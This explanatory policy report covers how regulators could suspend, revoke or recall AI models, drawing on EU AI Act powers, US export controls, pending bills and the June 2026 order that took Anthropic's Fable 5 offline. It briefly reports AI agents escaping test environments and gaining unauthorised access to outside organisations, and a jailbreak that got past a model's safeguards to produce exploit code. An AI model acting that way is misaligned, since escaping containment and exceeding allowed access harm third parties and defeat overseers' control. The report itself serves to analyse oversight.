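# Revoking and suspending AI licenses and recalling deployed AI models

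## What a license, a suspension and a recall act on when the product is an AI model

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license nuclear reactors, airlines and banks, and the agency that grants a license can usually suspend or revoke it. Some proposals would extend this arrangement to the most capable AI models. A model is an unusual product to license because it is a set of computer files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. By the time an agency decides that a model should not be in use, several parties may hold copies, some of them beyond the reach of both the agency and the developer.

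As of December 2026, the United States has no statute that licenses AI models, so agencies have no license to revoke. To understand how revocation would work there, one has to study powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, bills that have not become law, and industries that do have licenses. The existing powers can be strong. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Fable 5, a new model from the American developer Anthropic. The European Union does not license models either, but since August 2026 it has had powers to act against a model already on the market.

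### Weights, training and running a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. To train the network, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further.

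Once training ends, the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model further. Running the model, called "inference", means passing a request through the network and reading off the output. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without involving the developer. To stop the model from running, a regulator has to reach every machine that holds the weights, or the people who control those machines.

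A model is also different from the product most people see. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and filters. One model can be used in thousands of systems made by companies that had no part in training it.

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Customers use it over the internet through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. They receive the model's answers but not its weights. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone can download. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as when a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API. Each customer then has its own version, but the weights stay on computers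 that the developer or its cloud partners control.

### Where the copies are, and who can switch them off

The simplest case is a model hosted on the developer's own servers. Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company was removing access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

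Cutting off access to a model can also require a cloud partner to act. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude models through two services that look much alike to a customer. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, while AWS handles logins, access control and billing. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the machines and software that run the model. According to AWS's support page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter. So in June Anthropic needed AWS to act too. AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

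Some customers have a private installation, a copy of the model on systems closed to the developer. The best public evidence about these installations comes from a lawsuit. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that the company could disable its model during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed on the department's systems. The company also cannot see the department's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. But the customer has plenty of control. After the President told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, several blocked access within days, and the Defense Department gave its components 180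 days to remove the products from its systems. These facts concern one developer and one very security-conscious customer, and another contract might leave the developer a remote switch, but a regulator could not assume that one exists.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls their copy. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down their download pages, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misusers. But publication is irreversible, because anyone who kept the files can post them elsewhere. A stolen copy presents a regulator with much the same problem, and it may also be unclear who has it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

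A fine-tuned derivative of a model has altered weights, and who controls it depends on where the tuning happened. If a customer tuned the model through the developer's API, the derivative sits on servers that the developer or its partner runs. If somebody tuned downloaded weights, the developer may not know that the derivative exists. In distillation, an engineer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student has its own weights and keeps working when the teacher is shut down. Distillation can also be cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek fine-tuned one model on R1's outputs for about $10,000, excluding the cost of the student's earlier training.

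| Where the copy is | Who can switch it off | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer, for every customer at once | The weights stay in storage after the service stops |
| Cloud partner that runs the model itself | The partner, usually at the developer's request | The developer may have no access to the accounts where the model runs |
| Cloud partner that sells access while the developer runs the model | The developer; the partner can also block logins | The partner's block affects only customers who come through it |
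| Private installation | The customer, or the contractor that runs it | The developer may be unable to stop the model or see whether it is in use |
| Downloaded open weights | Each person who holds a copy | Hosting sites can remove their download pages, not the copies already taken |
| Stolen or leaked copy | Whoever holds it | The holder may be unknown or abroad |
| Fine-tuned derivative | The developer or its partner, if made through an API; otherwise whoever holds the altered weights | The developer may not know of derivatives made from downloaded weights |
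| Model trained on the first model's outputs | Whoever runs or holds the new model | Switching off the first model has no effect on it |

### Six remedies applied to one model

Officials and companies use half a dozen terms for removing a model from use, often loosely. Suppose a developer holds a license, under a country's licensing law, for a model with 1,000 API customers. Six hundred send requests to the developer's own servers, and the other 400 go through two cloud partners, each running its own copy of the weights. Another copy has leaked, and nobody knows who has it.

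A *suspension* temporarily halts what the license permits, and the developer can return to the market once it has met the agency's conditions. The developer stops serving its 600 direct customers but keeps the weights, so it can resume service without retraining the model. If the license binds only the developer, the partners could keep serving the other 400 customers, unless the statute also forbids them to host a suspended model. The suspension does not affect the leaked copy.

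Suspensions can be partial. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for developers who discover a danger after release. Most of the steps it lists stop short of shutdown, such as blocking particular users, capping the number of outputs per hour, filtering outputs and prohibiting high-stakes uses. An agency could order any of these steps. For example, it could require a developer to block 10 customers while the other 990 keep the model. But a narrowly worded order can still have a broad effect. The June 2026 directive covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for everyone to comply.

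*Revocation* ends the license permanently, and the developer must apply again from the start. On the first day, the 1,000 customers would notice no difference from a suspension, but they would have to replace the model, whereas they could wait out a suspension. Revocation doesn't delete the weights, so the developer could keep running the model inside the company unless the license also covered internal use.

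*Withdrawal* ends further supply but does not affect copies already supplied. The idea fits a drug in a pharmacy better than a hosted model, because an API customer holds no copy. Each answer is a new act of supply, so withdrawal cuts off the 600 direct customers along with any new ones. The partners, who hold two copies, may keep serving the 400 if the law regards them as buyers who have already received the product, but must stop if it regards them as part of the supply chain.

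A *recall* retrieves or disables the copies already supplied. Both partners would have to erase or disable their copies, which would also end service for the 400. The developer would also have to look for the leaked copy but would be unlikely to find it, so a recall would reliably reach only two of the three copies outside the developer's control.

*Rollback* replaces the version in service with an earlier one. It is the only one of the six that keeps all 1,000 customers supplied, though with an older model, and only if the developer and both partners have kept that model's weights. It does not change the leaked copy. A rollback replaces the entire set of weights. The California court found it undisputed that Claude models are not updated the way conventional software is, and that replacing one means installing a whole new model. At the Defense Department, each new Claude model also goes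 through security testing and independent evaluation before operational use. A rollback in a private installation could therefore take far longer than one on the developer's servers, unless the customer has already approved the earlier version.

A *deletion order* requires the destruction of data, weights or products built from them. The developer and the partners erase every copy they hold, including backups, and the customers cannot get the model back. If the order does not cover the training data and code, the developer can produce a similar model with another training run. The unknown holder of the leaked copy now has the only working one, and the developer can no longer examine the model to find out what that person could do with it. O'Brien and colleagues put market removal and destruction under one heading, "model shutdown". That may be adequate for a company's emergency plan, but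 a legal order would have to specify which of the two it meant.

### How the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal and recall separately. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, withdrawal is a measure meant to stop anyone from supplying an AI system that is still in the supply chain. Recall is any measure aiming at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system already supplied to deployers. Deployers are people and organisations that use a system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act's 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

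The European definition of recall includes disabling the use of a system, so it can cover switching off a hosted service whose customers never held a copy. Anthropic used the word in the same way in June, when it objected to "recalling" a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Both definitions also depend on a measure's aim, so a developer that asked everyone who had downloaded its weights to delete them would arguably have carried out a recall, even if most ignored the request.

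The harder problem is that Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. The provision that matters for general-purpose models, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission request that providers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Other definitions in Article 3 do include models: "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" each cover "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model".

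The definitions do not fit neatly when "system" is replaced with "model", which is the obvious way to carry them over. Suppose that one of the 1,000 customers has built a contract-drafting tool on the model and sells it to 50 law firms. Under the Act, that customer is a downstream provider and the law firms are the deployers. A recall that removed only the customer's access to the model would still disable the tool in all 50 firms, even though the Commission had found no fault with the tool. If the customer ran a private copy of the model instead, the Act would not settle whether recalling the model also meant recalling the tool, so the Commission would have to specify this in its request.

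## Finding the legal power to order a model off the market

As of December 2026, the European Commission and the US Commerce Department both have powers they can use to take a model away from its users. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose models. The Commerce Department's come from export-control law, which Congress wrote to control where sensitive goods and technology go. Several American proposals would create a power designed for AI models.

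### How the European Commission gets from a question to a recall

The Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers the office gained on August 2, 2026 as a series of escalating steps. Under Article 91, the office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model. Under Article 92, it can run its own evaluation of the model if the provider's answers are inadequate, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

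The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating a model. The Commission may ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU. The Commission can also ask the provider to take steps to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

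Under the European Commission's text of Article 93, only the request for mitigation requires an earlier evaluation, which must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The harshest requests, such as a recall, need only be "necessary and appropriate", the condition that applies to every measure in the article. On the wording alone, the Commission could ask for a recall without having evaluated the model. It would still have to justify skipping the milder measures, because EU institutions must act proportionately.

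The AI Office plans to try dialogue first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Article 93 also lets the office hold a "structured dialogue" before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a developer whose model had helped hackers might offer to limit the riskiest functions to customers it had vetted. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

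Such a settlement can keep a model on the market that the Commission might otherwise have tried to withdraw. It also gives the Commission specific commitments to enforce. Under Article 6 of the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures prove ineffective, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### Why a "request" is hard to refuse

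A Commission "request" for a measure under Article 93 is not optional, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not carry it out. Refusing information or blocking an evaluation is also "finable on its own", as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web.

But a fine does not itself take a model off the market. If a provider ignored a request to withdraw its model, the Commission would have to open proceedings, notify the company of its preliminary findings and give it a chance to answer before imposing a fine. The model could stay in service throughout. The difference may be minor for a company that expects to keep doing business in Europe, but it matters a great deal if the danger is a few days away.

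Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a faster route, letting it order interim measures by decision before it opens proceedings. These can include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act, but it does not need to have evaluated the model. The article sets no maximum length for the ban.

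So danger alone is not enough for an interim measure. Suppose a developer has done every assessment the Act requires and reported everything on time, and then someone finds a new way to misuse its model. The Commission could request mitigation or withdrawal under Article 93, but it would have trouble justifying an order under Article 5(3) unless it could point to a rule the developer had apparently broken.

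This power may also be less legally secure than its wording suggests. Article 93 does not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which concern the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. The regulation's recitals, which explain why the Commission adopted it, give no reason for a power to bar models. A developer under such an order could argue that the Commission had granted itself a power the legislators never gave it. The Commission could answer that a power to request a recall implies a lesser power to hold a model back temporarily.

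All of these powers concern the European market, so they apply to foreign companies that supply it but do not let the Commission order an American developer to stop serving Americans. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 also generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Until then, the Commission would struggle to find the infringement that an interim measure requires.

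The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

### The first inquiries, and whether the Act covers testing

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are the first test of these powers. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By July 31 the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

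Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews article summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said on October 14 that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

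By December 6 the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. Those would be proceedings toward a possible fine, so opening them would not in itself take any model off the market. It might even rule out interim measures, which Article 5(3) provides for only "before opening proceedings". The Commission could still make a request under Article 93.

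The companies have a serious legal objection, because the Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened in tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell also thought it a stretch to treat an agent as "put into service" because it had escaped, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

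The Commission also made a broader claim to Soares (2026), reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If that is right, a developer could breach the Act before releasing a model, even if the model never escaped. This is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce the Act during the testing phase, unless the Commission means that the duties apply during testing but it won't enforce them until something goes wrong.

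Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market", which do not fit a model that reached real systems without anyone releasing it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission has the legal powers it needs but that the AI Office lacks political backing, money and expertise.

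Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawal may be the wrong remedy, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. It would make more sense to block the launch with an interim measure or to request better containment. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the developer had fixed the safety problems. Pandit also pointed out that a provider can respond to market restrictions by saying that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. The next model might come from the same company with the same poor testing practices, which an order against one model would do little to change.

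### Export controls in the United States

The US government has not published its June 2026 order against Anthropic or stated the legal basis for it. The most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Press reports attributed the order to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the Act is the Commerce Department's main source of power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

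The Act allows the department to send a company a private letter, which officials call an is-informed letter, telling it that it needs an export license for a particular activity. The department must first find that the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Once it receives the letter, the company must stop the activity until it gets a license. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a first step toward a public rule.

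Just Security found the June order unprecedented in its breadth. Anthropic's models had been under no export restrictions, and the order put them off limits to every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Export law can cover the latter group because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export.

The power is poorly suited to removing a model from use because, on its face, it does not stop an American company from serving American citizens. The June order cut off American citizens only because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. A developer that could reliably check its users' nationality could comply with a similar order and keep much of its domestic business.

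The government reportedly acted out of concern about a way around the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities, which is also not an obvious case of developing weapons of mass destruction. The department may have had a good argument that it qualified, or may have relied on another provision, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the order.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government used export-control law for a purpose it was not designed for, after the model had already reached customers and without any agreed threshold for danger. The best defence of the department is that it had few alternatives. Just Security criticises the secrecy but observes that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the department may have no option except private, one-off directives.

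### Executive Order 14409 and licensing in practice

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that appeared to rule out licensing. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

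Section 3(c) of the executive order provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot cite the section as a source of licensing power. Section 5(a) leaves each agency's existing legal authority intact. The order therefore gave no agency the power to remove a model, but it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls.

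The President could not have gone much further without Congress. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a mandatory licensing system would need a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly have blocked such a system. But the article also argues that even a voluntary process can control the market. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a deadline for moving from early access to general release, so the government and a developer could agree to limit a model to a small group indefinitely.

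The order also does not specify what happens if the testers do not finish within the 30 days, or if they disagree with the developer about a fix. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently still release the model, but would know that it might face legal and financial retaliation.

Several critics believe the government is licensing models anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center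 argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it.

People with very different politics have also criticized the arrangement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary preapproval system and objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass.

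The administration's answer is in the executive order, which presents the framework as voluntary collaboration and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise says the order stops short of formal licensing or preclearance. It raises nearly the opposite concern from the critics, that the government may never see some of the models it is worried about if major developers decline to take part.

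The administration is right that no law forbids a developer to release a model without approval, and OpenAI would have broken no licensing rule by refusing the request in June. But the critics are right that refusing would have been risky, because an is-informed letter can impose a real license requirement, at least for exports, within hours. The informal process therefore has some of the force of a license without the protections a license gives its holder. If officials change their minds after informally approving a release, the developer has no written conditions that it can argue it has met.

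Some critics of the June action still want the government to have such a power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### What the American proposals would allow

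The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would license outside auditors, not models. Section 8, on emergency orders, would provide the power to stop a model.

Anthropic has been circulating a different plan, a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained and published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises Politico's report. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead make participation in a federal testing programme a condition of deployment.

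| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it | What would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | Development, deployment or use inside the company |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The model's release or use |
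| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The bill itself would prohibit deployment; the Energy Department would run the tests | The developer's failure to take part in testing or provide information | Deployment |

Orders under the FRONTIER Act would be temporary. According to PolicyRisk, provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and the Secretary could renew them. Repeated renewals could keep a model off the market for a long time. If a developer disobeyed an order, the Attorney General could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The power would also cover models that a company uses only internally, so the dispute over testing that the European Commission faces would be less of an obstacle.

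Policy Gradients, a newsletter sympathetic to the bill, singles out the emergency power as unique. The main argument for the power is speed, since one official could act on a preliminary determination without first persuading a judge. That is also a reason for caution, because the official would be the Commerce Secretary, whose department was behind the June order, and the main check on a poorly supported finding would be a court case after the model had gone offline.

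Other critics think the power is too narrow. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report a loss of control over a model even if it harmed nobody, but the government could act only on large events. If a model broke out of its test environment and did little damage, officials would learn about it promptly but could not suspend the model unless they could connect the escape to an imminent catastrophe. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises the more practical problem that the bill barely defines the office that would have to do this work.

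Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide whether to suspend a model, and only over a risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a court to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

Anthropic has good reason to want this. Politico described the June decision as the product of a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and the company's executives. A court hearing would force the government to explain its decision, and a numerical threshold would make it harder to remove a model over a minor flaw or a political quarrel. It is less clear how well the draft would prevent a repeat of the June decision, because its ban covers agencies other than the Commerce Department, which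 administers export controls. That would depend on whether the final text made the court route the department's only option too.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

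Calvin's objection seems to be the most important one, and adding a line to the bill would easily fix it. Having a judge decide instead of an official is a harder trade-off. Judges can act within hours on emergency requests, but a judge who owes the department no deference would have to form an independent view of a technical forecast. That could be difficult in cases like the summer's hacks. They fall within the draft's listed causes, but none of those reported by October appears to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the department would have to prove that a small incident was a sign of an imminent large one.

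Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

As introduced, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is stricter about deploying a model but vaguer about removing one. A developer could deploy an advanced system only after joining the testing programme and giving the Energy Department any code, training data or weights it asked for. But the bill does not require the system to pass the tests. A company that cooperated fully could deploy a model that had tested badly, and the department would need some other law to remove it.

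Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a broader plan in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The government could then intervene before a model has customers or, unless somebody has stolen the weights, copies outside the developer's control. But officials would have to judge a model's dangers before anybody could test the finished version. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

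Senators are still negotiating over how much of this authority the government should have. Politico reported in October that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a safety bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Democrat Maria Cantwell and some safety groups were holding out for a larger government role in reviewing models.

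## Worked case: the June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The order stood for 18 days and ended in a negotiated agreement, without a court ruling.

### From release to shutdown

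Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. That model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look useful for a cyberattack.

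The government already had doubts about how Anthropic was handling Mythos, which the company had first released to selected companies in April. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use the model, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

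Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

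The two sides give different accounts of June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as refusing, since Anthropic said it thought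 the finding was minor, and officials could easily have taken that as a no.

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The shutdown took more than four hours. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent a greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute. The script received its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans too

Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies of the letter. Its main demand was that Anthropic get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report, published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report, published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to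 foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The copies also show which powers the department used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies and a rule on diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department therefore did not have to argue that the models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt over the internet "releases" any technology.

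Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. To obey the order while still serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the immigration status of every user, including those who worked for American companies. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The order also covered the company's own foreign staff, so an engineer on a work visa could not legally use the model, even to help repair it.

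The worldwide shutdown seems to have been deliberate. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the department wanted a complete halt but wrote an order about foreign nationals because export law is concerned with foreigners. Such an order is hard to review, because a court or congressional committee would ask whether it was reasonable to deny the models to foreign nationals, when the real decision was to deny them to everyone.

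The department's next letter, on June 26, was much easier to comply with. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, and it exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic knows which organisation holds each account, so it could follow the letter without checking anyone's nationality. Fable 5 was open to anyone who signed up, so no such list was possible. For a public product, an agency could give the developer time to build identity checks or, if it had the power, order a complete halt for a stated number of days.

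### What the jailbreak did and did not show

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered.

Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. His argument has some force because Anthropic itself had repeatedly called Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 was fit for the public only because of its safeguards. A flaw in them could be serious even if the first people to exploit it had done nothing alarming.

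Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the model had done only routine defensive work. It later ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to security expert Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

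Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have obtained by using the same technique for a few more weeks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, though it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The government has not published its own tests, which could have settled the question. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first round of changes not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap.

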